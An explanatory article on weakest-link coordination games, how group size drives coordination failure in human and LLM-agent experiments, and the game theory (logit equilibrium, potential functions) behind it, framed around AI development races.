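# Group size and weakest-link coordination failure in AI development races with many players

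## What is a weakest-link game?

In a weakest-link game, several players each choose how much effort to make, effort is costly, and everyone's benefit depends on the lowest effort in the group. Economists also call it the minimum-effort game. A common illustration is a convoy, which travels at the speed of its slowest ship, so a captain who burns extra fuel to go faster gains nothing. All the players prefer the outcome in which everyone makes a high effort, and once they reach it, none of them has a reason to change their effort. They can still fail to reach it, because one player's high effort is wasted unless all the others match it.

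Economists have used the game to think about teamwork in firms and the reliability of computer systems. It may also describe the development of advanced AI. Several companies and states are building it at the same time, and if one careless developer could cause a disaster that affected everyone, the others' care would protect nobody. The number of players would then matter a great deal. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) brings together earlier experiments in which pairs usually settle on high effort, while groups of six or more almost always fall to the lowest level.

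### From two hunters to many

The simplest version has two players with two choices each, and comes from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* about men hunting a stag. The hunt succeeds only if every man stays at his post, but a man who leaves to chase a passing hare gets a small, certain meal and spoils the hunt for the rest. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) assigns payoffs to these choices for two hunters. A hunter who chases hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who hunts stag gets 4 if the other does the same, and 0 if he does not.

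This game has two stable outcomes in which both hunters do the same thing: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only his own choice. Both hunters prefer the stag outcome. But a hunter who thinks his partner will hunt stag with probability p expects 4p from the stag and 3 from the hare, so he should hunt stag only if p is at least 75%. As Skyrms puts it, the hunters need a measure of trust. A hunter who has no idea what his partner will do, and so sets p at one half, does better with the hare, which is why game theorists call hare hunting "risk dominant".

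Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume. Two men rowing a boat get nowhere unless both pull, and the worst result for either is to pull alone. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each sees that the project will collapse if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought it impossible for a thousand people to agree on such a thing. Skyrms explains this by saying that the problem of trust multiplies when everyone has to cooperate. In an n-player stag hunt with the same payoffs, where the hunt needs all n hunters, a hunter still has to be 75% confident that everyone else will take part, but with ten hunters that means all nine others.

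### The minimum-effort payoff

Effort often comes in degrees, and the minimum-effort game allows for that. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, give player i, one of n players who choose efforts e₁ to eₙ, this payoff:

payoff to i = min(e₁, …, eₙ) − c × eᵢ

The first term is the lowest effort in the group, and everyone receives it. The second is the cost of the player's own effort. The effort cost, c, is the cost of one more unit of effort as a fraction of the gain from raising the group's minimum by one unit.

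When c lies between 0 and 1, every common effort level is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose c is 0.5 and everyone chooses 4, so each player earns 4 − 2 = 2. A player who alone moves up to 5 leaves the minimum at 4 and earns 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. A player who alone drops to 3 lowers the minimum to 3 and earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. In general, going one unit above the others loses c, and going one unit below them loses 1 − c. Both losses are positive, so no player gains by moving alone. Unequal efforts are not an equilibrium, because any player above the minimum would earn more by cutting back to it.

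When all players choose the same effort e, each earns (1 − c) × e, so they all rank the equilibria in the same order. The efficient equilibrium, which is best for everyone, is the one with the highest effort. Goeree and Holt point out that the argument holds for any number of players. The set of equilibria is therefore the same for a pair as for a group of a hundred, and it is also the same for any c below 1. This means it doesn't reflect the reasonable expectation that players will choose higher effort when c is low and the group is small.

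Weber's experiments used a version with seven effort levels. Each step up in the group's minimum adds 20 cents to everyone's payoff, and each step up in a player's own choice costs that player 10 cents, so c is 0.5. These are the corner cells of the payoff table:

| Own choice | Lowest choice in the group is 7 | Lowest choice in the group is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | $0.90 | −$0.30 |
| 1 | cannot occur | $0.30 |

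One cell is empty because a player who chooses 1 makes the minimum 1, so that choice always pays 30 cents. Choosing 7 pays 90 cents if everyone else also chooses 7, but loses 30 cents if anyone chooses 1. The levels in between are compromises, so a player who chooses 4 earns 60 cents if nobody goes lower and nothing if somebody chooses 1. With 40 cents added to every cell, this is the game that John Van Huyck and colleagues used in 1990 in the first experiments of this kind.

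Any player can see from the table that 7 is best if everyone chooses it, but not whether the others will choose it. Doubt about what the other players will do, even when everyone knows the rules and the payoffs, is called strategic uncertainty. It can arise even if no player is selfish or foolish. Someone who would gladly choose 7 may choose a lower number for fear that another player will, and that other player may be just as willing to choose 7 and have the same fear.

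### How reliable must the other players be?

Suppose a player is choosing between 7 and 1, and expects that either all the others will choose 7 or at least one of them will choose 1. If p is the probability that they all choose 7, the player earns 0.90p − 0.30(1 − p) on average by choosing 7, and 0.30 by choosing 1. Choosing 7 earns at least as much on average when 1.20p ≥ 0.60, that is, when p is at least one half.

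The result still holds when the other players can also choose levels in between. Moving from 6 to 7 costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents only if every other player is at 7, so the move is worth taking only if the chance of that is at least one half. If it is, every lower step is worth taking too. For other effort costs, the required chance is c.

Group size affects how likely it is that all the other players choose 7. If each of the n − 1 others independently chooses 7 with probability q, the chance that they all do is q^(n−1). For this chance to reach one half, q must be at least 0.5^(1/(n−1)). The last column below shows the chance that all the others choose 7 if each has a 90% chance of doing so.

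| Players (n) | Reliability needed from each other player | Chance that all others choose 7 if each is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 71% | 81% |
| 4 | 79% | 73% |
| 6 | 87% | 59% |
| 10 | 93% | 39% |

With a single partner who is 90% reliable, choosing 7 earns 78 cents on average. With nine partners, each just as reliable, it earns about 16 cents, roughly half of what the safe choice pays. The safe choice starts to pay more on average once the group reaches eight players.

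The others can be less reliable when effort costs less. In a group of ten, each of the nine others has to be 77% reliable when c = 0.1 and 99% reliable when c = 0.9.

The same expression appears in evolutionary theory. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, studies a large population that forms random groups of n, in which the more successful behaviour spreads. If a group benefits only when all its members cooperate, cooperation spreads when the share of cooperators starts above c^(1/(n−1)) and dies out when it starts below. When c is one half, this threshold rises from 50% in groups of two to about 93% in groups of ten.

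These figures depend heavily on the assumption that players choose independently. Suppose instead that the nine other players all follow the same custom, and that there is a 60% chance that the custom is to choose 7. Each player is then only 60% likely to choose 7, far below the 93% needed under independence, but the chance that all nine do so is also 60%, so 7 is still worth choosing. When choices are perfectly correlated, group size does not affect the calculation. Most real groups are probably between these two cases, since their members share some but not all of their information and habits. For such groups the percentages in the table are too strict, but how much too strict depends on how closely the choices are linked, which is hard to know.

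### How it differs from the prisoner's dilemma

A weakest-link game is easy to confuse with the prisoner's dilemma, the better-known model of failed cooperation, because both can leave everyone worse off than necessary. In Skyrms's version of the dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 2 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, even for a player who is certain the other will cooperate.

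In a weakest-link game, a player loses by cheating: one who drops to 1 while everyone else chooses 7 earns 30 cents instead of 90. Reassurance can therefore be enough to bring about cooperation, because a player who becomes confident that the others will make the effort does best by making it too. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by cheating even when confident that the others will cooperate, so cooperation needs a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating.

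Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes the dilemma above and supposes that after each round there is a 60% chance of another. Each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects, then retaliates by defecting in every later round. Two retaliators earn an expected total of 7.5 each, while a constant defector who meets a retaliator earns 7. Two constant defectors earn 5 each, and a retaliator who meets a constant defector earns 4. Both retaliating and both defecting are equilibria, which makes this a stag hunt. Defecting against a retaliator no longer brings a gain, but cooperation still requires trust. With these payoffs, retaliating does at least as well as constant defection only if the chance that the other player is a retaliator is at least two thirds.

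### Other ways in which efforts combine

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules for how individual contributions determine the amount of a public good, which benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped provide it. Under the sum rule, the amount depends only on the total contribution. Under the weakest-link rule, it depends only on the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer (1985) writes this as X = min xᵢ in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Under the best-shot rule, it depends only on the largest contribution. Later writers added the threshold rule, under which the benefit arrives only once contributions pass a certain level.

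| Rule | What the group gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Depends on the total of all efforts | A city wall whose strength reflects all the work that its builders put in |
| Weakest link | Depends on the lowest effort | A line of people passing bricks by hand |
| Best shot | Depends on the highest effort | Several walls round a city, of which only the tallest matters |
| Threshold | Nothing until enough players take part | Predators that can catch their prey only if enough of them encircle it |

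The example of the walls comes from Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper on computer security, and the example of the predators comes from De Jaegher. Sandler's *Global Public Goods* (2023) lists global examples: cutting greenhouse gas emissions under the sum rule, the integrity of a global network under weakest link, diverting a comet under best shot, and a tsunami warning system under threshold.

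The rule affects how tempting it is to leave the work to others. In Varian's two-player model of the sum rule, the player with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other does none. Under weakest link, a player who slacks lowers his own benefit along with everyone else's. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) therefore expected free riding to be least under weakest link and greatest under best shot, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. But their players moved in turn, which makes a weakest-link game much easier. Varian shows that when two players move in turn, only the best equilibrium remains, because the first can choose a high effort knowing that the second will match it. Hirshleifer used this argument to justify the best equilibrium as the reasonable one to expect. Players who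 choose at the same time can't be sure that the others will match a high effort.

With two choices per player, the n-player stag hunt is the threshold game in which the required number of cooperators, k, equals n. If k is below n, one defector no longer ruins the result, but free riding becomes possible again. For example, if eight out of ten cooperators are enough and all ten cooperate, any one of them can stop and save the cost without reducing the group's benefit. De Jaegher finds that the harm from free riding can outweigh the advantage of tolerating defectors. In randomly formed groups of seven with a threshold of four, the chance that one player's contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold is never above 31%, so cooperation cannot last if it costs more than 31% of the benefit. With a threshold of seven, cooperation can last at any cost below the full benefit, provided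 that enough of the population cooperates at first.

Some situations that look like weakest-link games are not. Hirshleifer's illustration was an island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dyke, so that the sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that an islander who distrusts his neighbour can build a dyke round his own land. If two owners split a square island down the middle, the one who does this has to wall three side lengths instead of two, but he no longer depends on his neighbour. The neighbour can then rely on the inner wall and build only along the shore. The objection is sound, and a useful test of any proposed example is whether a careful player can protect itself separately, and how much extra that would take.

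Players in real cases also differ in their cost of effort and in how much they value the result. Varian shows that in a weakest-link game, the player with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost limits how high even the best equilibrium can be. If players are drawn at random from a varied population, reliability therefore falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very low ratio. Under the sum rule, reliability rises with group size, since the chance of including someone with a very high ratio increases. When all the players are identical, Varian's weakest-link model gives the same best equilibrium for any number of them. Everyone in Weber's game has the same payoff table, so differences in cost or benefit cannot explain why large groups do worse than pairs.

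## How does group size affect coordination in experiments?

The minimum-effort game has the same equilibria for a large group as for a pair, but in experiments large groups do far worse. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) first reported this result.

### The first experiments

Their players were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, who could not talk to each other. The same group played ten rounds, and in each round every student chose an effort from 1 to 7. Payoffs were those in the table above plus 40 cents in every cell, so each student earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. After each round the experimenters announced the group's lowest choice. They occasionally announced all the choices instead, which seems to have made little difference. According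 to *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991), a student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session.

Choices varied widely in the first round but soon fell. In all seven sessions that Weber counts with groups of this size, the minimum was 1 in every round after the third. By the tenth round, 72% of the students were choosing 1, and the rest earned less because they paid for extra effort that brought no return.

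Some of the groups went on to play five rounds in which effort cost nothing, so choosing 7 could never lose money. In the first of these rounds 84% of the students chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did. Crawford takes the contrast as a sign that the students understood their incentives and that strategic uncertainty had caused the earlier collapse. When the experimenters restored the cost, the students did not expect high effort to continue, and effort collapsed again, faster than before: 84% reached 1 within five rounds.

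Even if each of 15 players independently has a 96% chance of choosing 7, all 15 do so only 54% of the time. When effort is free, a player loses nothing by staying at 7 after someone else chooses a lower number, but when each unit costs 10 cents, every such round is a reason to cut back.

Late in some sessions, the experimenters split the large group into pairs and kept the original costs. Of the 14 pairs that stayed together from round to round, 12 reached the efficient equilibrium. Within seven rounds, 90% of the students in these fixed pairs had reached 7, even though they had usually been through the collapse of a large group twice, once before the free rounds and once after. The same students coordinated well with one partner after failing in a large group with the same payoff table, so it is hard to attribute the earlier failure to unusually cautious students.

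### Results for different group sizes

Weber pooled these sessions with later experiments on variants of the same seven-level game. The table gives the percentage of groups at each minimum in the fifth round.

| Players | Number of groups | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 4% | 0% | 11% | 15% | 15% | 37% |
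| 6 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Coordination falls most steeply when a third player is added. About 32 of the 37 pairs had a minimum of 7, compared with 5 of the 27 groups of three, whose results covered almost the whole range. The table includes no groups of four or five, so it doesn't show where between three and six players the last successes disappear.

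Some of the rows include very few groups. If half of all groups of nine could reach 7, two groups chosen at random would both fail one time in four. The lower rows are much more convincing together. They contain 24 groups of six or more players, of which 22 had a minimum of 1 and none had a minimum above 3. If as many as one in eight such groups could reach 7, all 24 would fail only about 4% of the time. Weber then added five groups of 12, with students from Stanford, the California Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon, who played for 12 rounds. None settled above 1.

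Although the fifth round is early, Weber reports that groups which had reached the bottom were unable to raise their minimum afterwards. Devetag and Ortmann's survey *When and Why?* (2006) lists ten later papers that found the same collapse, some of them also in Weber's table. Those of the ten that used the original payoffs had groups of 6 to 14.

Comparisons across separate experiments don't isolate the effect of group size, because the students and instructions also differed. The 1990 sessions partly address this problem, since the players in pairs had also played in the large groups. Overall, the evidence that group size affects coordination in this game when players get no help is about as strong as small experiments can provide.

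### Is it size, or having the same partner?

The pairs that did so well had the advantage of fixed partners as well as small size. Van Huyck and colleagues also ran pairs whose partners changed every round, and effort there showed no clear trend up or down.

Keeping the same partner therefore explains part of the pairs' success. It can't explain all of the difference between pairs and large groups, because the large groups also kept the same members and still fell to 1, while the pairs whose partners changed at least avoided that collapse. So size has an effect of its own, but the gap between 86% and 0% also includes the effect of a stable relationship, which only a small group can use well.

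Suppose one player in a fixed pair stays at 7 while the other chooses 4. If the second player tries 5, the minimum rises to 5 and both immediately earn more, which rewards the first player's patience. With changing partners, the benefit of that patience goes to a stranger. In a group of 15 where several players choose 4, one of them who tries 5 just loses 10 cents, because the others keep the minimum from rising. Crawford observes that only the students in fixed pairs seemed to consider how their choices would influence others later. Everyone else used the past mainly to predict what the others would do.

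A two-player stag hunt from 2001 gives more direct evidence. Devetag and Ortmann recount that Clark and Sefton told some players that they would keep the same partner and others that they would not. Expecting to keep the same partner doubled the share of players who chose the risky, cooperative option in the first round, from 30% to 60%, before anyone had any history to go on.

Group size also hurts coordination because one low choice determines everyone's payoff. In a second set of experiments, published in 1991, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil removed this rule by making pay depend on the median choice in groups of nine. These groups did not fall to the lowest choice, and nearly all of them converged within ten rounds on their first-round median. Devetag and Ortmann point out that the comparison is imperfect, because the median game also penalized choices far from the group's much more heavily.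 In later experiments, van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin varied both the rule and the group size, with five or seven players whose pay depended on the second- or fourth-lowest choice. Both affected players' first choices, but the rule had the larger effect.

### Large groups that do better

The best counterexample to Weber's table comes from Copenhagen, where Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, ran a standard version of the game and found that even groups of six often reached the efficient equilibrium. In experiments of the same design in other countries, this had hardly ever happened. Many things could explain a difference between countries, including how each laboratory recruits. But within their own experiments, the minimum also rose with the share of Danes in the group, which is harder to attribute to things like recruitment.

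Danes are known for trusting strangers, which may explain the result. If everyone expects high effort from the others, the expectation comes true. The correlation with nationality doesn't prove that trust is responsible, and a group of six is much smaller than a group of 15. Still, the result means that the row for groups of six in Weber's table depends partly on who played, so "80% fall to 1" can't be assumed to hold for any six decision-makers.

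Devetag and Ortmann accept that experimenters can reproduce the collapse, but expect it to be "the exception rather than the rule", both in experiments and in the wider world. They argue that later experiments found many ways of raising effort, including communication and longer play, and that most of these make the experiment more like ordinary life. People who depend on each other outside a laboratory can usually talk and watch what the others do. On this view, the 1990 design is unusual because it removed nearly everything that normally helps people coordinate.

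The survey is convincing on how fragile the collapse is, but its conclusion about situations outside the laboratory is much less secure. Devetag and Ortmann complain that experimenters have hardly tried to match their games to data from real situations, and that many studies changed several things at once, which made a statistical summary impossible. Some of the remedies also worked only partly. In one experiment, more rounds raised effort, but not to the highest level. Real situations can be harder than the experiments as well as easier. How often large groups fail in practice depends on the mix of harder and easier situations, which we can't determine from a list of successful remedies.

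### Groups of eighty

The experiments described so far used small groups. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, connected laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and recruited 1,246 people to compare groups of 10 with groups of about 80. They used a different coordination game, modelled on a bank run. Each player has one unit of money in a bank and must either withdraw it or wait. Each gets 2 if everyone waits, but only 1 if everyone withdraws and the bank runs out. A player who withdraws while most others wait gets 1.54 in the riskier version of the game and 1.33 in the safer one.

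This is a threshold game, which is much more forgiving than a weakest-link game. If one player in a group of ten withdraws in the riskier version, the nine who wait still get 1.88 each. Waiting remains the better choice as long as fewer than 30% of players withdraw, or fewer than half in the safer version. Because these limits are percentages, a group of 80 can tolerate eight times as many withdrawals as a group of ten. The experimenters worked through several theories of how players select an equilibrium, and none predicted a difference between the two group sizes.

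Each group played 50 paid rounds without talking. The table lists a group under an outcome if at least 80% of its members acted in line with that outcome over the last ten rounds.

| Version | Groups of 10 | Groups of about 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier | 5 waited, 5 withdrew, 2 followed the announcements | All 8 withdrew |
| Safer | All 6 waited | All 4 waited |

The announcements in the table were public forecasts of how many people would withdraw. A computer generated them at random, and the players knew it. Two of the small groups still used them as a signal for when to wait and when to withdraw. No large group ended up doing so, though one came close for a while.

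In the riskier version, the large groups did not start out more pessimistic. In the first paid round, 64% of players in large groups withdrew against 68% in small groups in one set of sessions, and 31% against 23% in the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The difference grew as players reacted to each other. Over all the paid rounds, large groups averaged about 90% withdrawals and small groups between 39% and 61%. Arifovic and colleagues suggest that this happened because players in a large group are less sure what the others will do and because each has less influence on the result. The players' answers to a questionnaire afterwards supported the first reason.

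In the safer version, all four groups of some 80 strangers reached the best outcome, although the players could not speak to each other. Large groups can therefore cooperate when they can survive many dropouts and the cautious choice pays only moderately well. In the riskier version, every group of 80 failed even though groups of ten had been half-successful, so results from small experiments may not extend to large groups. Between 4 and 10 players, size may matter little in some games. Arifovic and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Heinemann and others that found no difference between groups of 4, 7 and 10 in a broader class of coordination games.

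### AI agents as players

Researchers have begun to test AI models on the same games. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six games, including a weakest-link game. In the standard set-up, ten agents each chose an effort from 0 to 10 in each of five rounds. An agent's payoff was twice the lowest effort minus its own effort, so c was 0.5, as in the 1990 experiments. Other runs had 6, 16 or 20 agents.

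The agents did far better than most human groups of that size. In the weakest-link game, 64% of the results came within 20% of the best outcome, and group size had no credible effect. However, the estimate of that effect pools all six games, so it could hide an effect in one of them. The standard instructions also told the agents that everyone would do best if they all chose 10, which comes close to recommending that choice.

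High effort also doesn't always indicate cooperation. Several of the smallest models chose almost exactly 10 in the weakest-link game, but they also took nearly the maximum from a shared pool in another game, where taking less would have been better for the group. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models favour extreme choices. Some larger models, which adapted more to the rules of each game, chose efforts averaging between 6.1 and 9.5.

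The players in each game also appear to have been copies of a single model. Copies are likely to reason alike, so twenty of them may behave more like one player than twenty. Agents from different developers, with different instructions, would be a much better test of whether AI systems avoid the human pattern. Kumar and colleagues did not test the leading proprietary models.

In other tasks, group size does affect AI agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify individual models' biases, create new ones or reverse a model's preferences, and that these effects change with group size, but not proportionally. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo and colleagues measured how large a group of identical agents could get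 and still reach consensus. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus with 1,000, the most they tested. These models are now old, and more capable ones generally reached consensus in larger groups. But agreeing with a majority is easier than making an effort that any one of the other agents can waste by doing less.

### From students to organisations

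Firms and governments differ from student subjects in ways that can make coordination easier or harder. Most obviously, they can talk to each other. Communication reliably helps small groups coordinate, though Weber notes that large groups find coordination difficult even when they can communicate. Organisations also have years to build a relationship, so experiments with fixed pairs are a better guide to two rival firms than those in which partners change.

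The stakes in the experiments were tiny. A student who chose 7 in a group that fell to 1 gave up 60 cents. Multiplying every payoff by a million would not change the calculation for a player who cares only about average earnings, because c is a ratio and would stay the same. But larger stakes could change how carefully people think and how much risk they are willing to bear. Devetag and Ortmann remark that researchers had hardly studied the effect of attitudes to risk directly.

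In other respects, the students' task was easier than the one AI companies may face. They all had the same payoffs, so nobody had a private reason to prefer low effort, as an organisation with unusually high costs might. They also learned the exact minimum after every round, whereas a company may have to judge how careful its competitors are from what they choose to publish. Groups that failed could try again a minute later.

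In the experiments above, each human player was one person acting alone, but an organisation's decision usually comes out of discussion among several people. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010), in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*, note that earlier research had concentrated on individuals, and found that coordination was more efficient when the players were teams. Six organisations may therefore coordinate better than six students would, even without communicating with one another.

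## Why do small errors and doubts matter more in larger groups?

Group size and effort cost change how people play the minimum-effort game, but not its Nash equilibria. Nash equilibrium assumes that players are certain of each other's choices, so it doesn't account for the chance of being wrong or the resulting loss. A player who is sure that everyone else will choose 7 should choose 7, however many others there are.

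John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general theory for choosing among equilibria gives priority to the outcome that is best for everyone. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, compared the theory with the 1990 experiments. The theory predicts a choice of 7 for every group size, which matched 31% of first choices in the large groups and 37% in pairs with changing partners. Without that priority, it favours the less risky equilibrium and predicts 1 for the large groups. Only 2% of students in those groups chose 1 at first, but most chose it by the end. A good explanation therefore has to cover how choices change from round to round as well as how risky they are.

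Most later explanations describe how the effects of players' mistakes or differing expectations build up. They differ on how much group size matters, and even on whether small errors lead a group to lower or higher effort.

### Players who usually choose the better option

In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that players are less likely to make a mistake that lowers their payoff a lot than one that lowers it a little, and that each player's beliefs about the others match how often the others actually choose each option.

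The usual version is the logit equilibrium. If two options have expected payoffs π₁ and π₂, a player chooses the first with this probability:

Pr(option 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(π₁ − π₂)/μ))

The noise parameter, μ, is in the same units as the payoffs. If μ is 5 cents, a player chooses the better of two options 88% of the time when it pays 10 cents more, but only 55% of the time when it pays 1 cent more. As μ approaches zero, the player almost always picks the better option, and when μ is very large, the choice is close to a coin toss.

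In a weakest-link game, one player's mistakes give the others a reason to make less effort, and this effect grows with group size. Suppose there are two effort levels one unit apart, c is 0.25, μ is 0.2, and raising the group's minimum by one unit is worth 1. If each player chooses high effort with probability q, the average payoff from high effort is q^(n−1) − 0.25 higher than from low effort.

If two players are each certain that the other will choose high effort, each does so 98% of the time because of the noise. Once they allow for each other's mistakes, the rate falls to 97% and stays there.

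Ten players who start out equally certain, are no more careless than the two players, and face the same cost of effort also choose high effort 98% of the time at first. But the chance that all nine others choose it is only 81%. This makes high effort less attractive, so its share falls to 94%, which lowers the chance that all nine others choose it to 59%. As the players keep adjusting, the share drops to 85%, then 46%, and settles at about 22%.

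Philip Haile and colleagues proved in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium, in its most general form, can fit any behaviour. Goeree and colleagues reply that this happens only if the errors can favour one option over another. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, players must choose two equally good options with equal probability, and must choose the better of two unequal options more than half the time. Data can then contradict the theory, particularly when researchers use the same value of μ for several versions of a game.

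### The potential function

Goeree and Holt use a shortcut to find which equilibrium small errors favour. A potential function is a single formula for the whole group. When one player alone changes effort, its value changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. For the minimum-effort game it is:

V = min(e₁, …, eₙ) − c × (e₁ + … + eₙ)

To check this, suppose one player raises effort by one unit. The first term changes by as much as the group's minimum effort does, and the second falls by c. The player's own payoff changes by the same amount.

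If everyone chooses the same effort e, the potential is:

V = e − nce = e(1 − nc)

The potential is greatest at the highest effort when nc is below 1 and at the lowest effort when nc is above 1. When nc equals 1, the potential is the same for every common effort.

The formula is easier to understand if ten players who all chose 4 move to 5 one at a time. Each of the first nine loses c and gains nothing, because somebody is still at 4. The tenth also loses c but gains 1 by raising the minimum to 5. The ten changes in payoff add up to 1 − 10c, which is the change in the potential.

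This sum differs from the group's total gain. Once all ten have moved, each is better off by 1 − c, so high effort is best for everyone whatever the value of nc. The potential includes the benefit only once, because only one player gains it from their own step, and includes the cost ten times.

With c at one half, nc is exactly 1 for a pair, 1.5 for a group of three, and 7 to 8 for the groups of 14 to 16 in the 1990 experiments. In the rounds in which effort was free, it was zero. The potential therefore favours the lowest effort in the large groups when effort has a cost and the highest when it has none, which is how the students behaved. Larger groups can stay below the boundary only if effort is cheaper:

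| Effort cost (c) | Largest group for which the potential favours the highest effort | Group size exactly on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 20 |

The rule also fits the pairs whose partners changed every round. They were exactly on the boundary, and their efforts showed no clear trend. But it can't explain why nearly all pairs with fixed partners reached an effort of 7, since nc was the same for them. The potential describes a single round, so it leaves out the value of patience with a partner one will meet again. The rule also can't explain why Danish groups of six did much better than groups of six elsewhere in experiments of the same design.

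### From the potential to a range of efforts

Real choices are spread over many effort levels, and the logit equilibrium gives the whole distribution. Let F(e) be the share of choices below e, and let f(e) be the density, which measures how common choices near e are. For two players, Goeree and Holt derive this condition, in which f′(e) is the slope of the density:

μ f′(e) = f(e) × [1 − F(e) − c]

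The bracketed term is a player's net gain from slightly more effort. Extra effort costs c per unit and raises the minimum only if the other player's effort is above e, which has probability 1 − F(e). Higher efforts become more common when this probability exceeds c and less common when it is below c.

With n players, extra effort raises the minimum only if all n − 1 others are above e:

μ f′(e) = f(e) × [(1 − F(e))^(n−1) − c]

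The most common effort is the one at which the bracket is zero, where the chance that everyone else chooses a higher effort equals c. When c is one half, a pair has half of its choices above that point. In a group of 15, about 95% of choices must be above it for the chance that all 14 others are higher to reach one half, so the most common effort is very near the bottom of the range.

Adding up the n-player condition over all effort levels gives a simpler result:

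μ × [f(highest effort) − f(lowest effort)] = 1/n − c

The 1/n is the chance that one player's extra unit of effort raises the minimum. If all n players choose effort in the same way, each is equally likely to be the lowest, and only the lowest player's extra effort helps. That unit costs c, so the highest effort is more common than the lowest when c is below 1/n and less common when c is above it. This is the same boundary, nc = 1. As μ gets smaller, the right-hand side stays the same, so the difference between the two densities has to grow.

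*Minimum-effort coordination games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2001) showed that the minimum-effort game has only one logit equilibrium for any given amount of noise, although it has infinitely many Nash equilibria when effort can vary continuously. Effort in the logit equilibrium falls as the effort cost or the number of players rises. As the noise vanishes, effort converges to the highest level if the number of players times the effort cost is below 1, and to the lowest if it is above 1.

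People don't need to solve these equations to reach a logit equilibrium. In *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2004), players keep moving towards higher expected payoffs, with random disturbances, and this process settles at a logit equilibrium in games that have a potential function.

A similar result holds if players know exactly what they want to do but carry it out imperfectly. In *Noisy Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Carlsson and Ganslandt (1998) add a small error to each player's chosen effort and find a single solution, connected to the potential, that agrees with the 1990 experiments. When all players aim for the same effort but miss it slightly, each again has a 1/n chance of being the lowest.

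### Tests with pairs and groups of three

Goeree and Holt tested the theory in six sessions, each with ten students at the University of Virginia. The experimenters paired the students at random for ten rounds. Each student chose any effort from 110 to 170, including fractions, and earned, in cents, the lower of the pair's two efforts minus c times the student's own effort. The value of c was 1/4 in three sessions (nc = 0.5) and 3/4 in the other three (nc = 1.5).

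All the sessions began with averages near 140, the middle of the range, and first choices did not differ detectably between the two costs. By the fifth round, choices at the two costs had clearly separated. In the last three rounds, every choice in the low-cost sessions was above 140 and almost every choice in the high-cost sessions was below it. With only six sessions, chance would put all three low-cost averages above all three high-cost ones one time in 20. In two more sessions, which lasted 20 rounds, choices stopped moving towards the extremes after the sixth or seventh round.

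Goeree and Holt then chose the value of μ that best fitted the last three rounds of the original sessions, which was 7.4. With the same value, they predicted the results for groups of three:

| Players | Effort cost (c) | nc | Predicted final average | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 154 | 159 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1.5 | 126 | 126 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 0.3 | 154 | Stuck at the maximum, 170, after round 7 |
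| 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 129 | Close to the prediction |

The first two rows are a weaker test than they look, because μ was fitted to those results. The predictions for groups of three were made in advance. Both were right about the direction, and one was close to the final average, but there was only one session for each cost.

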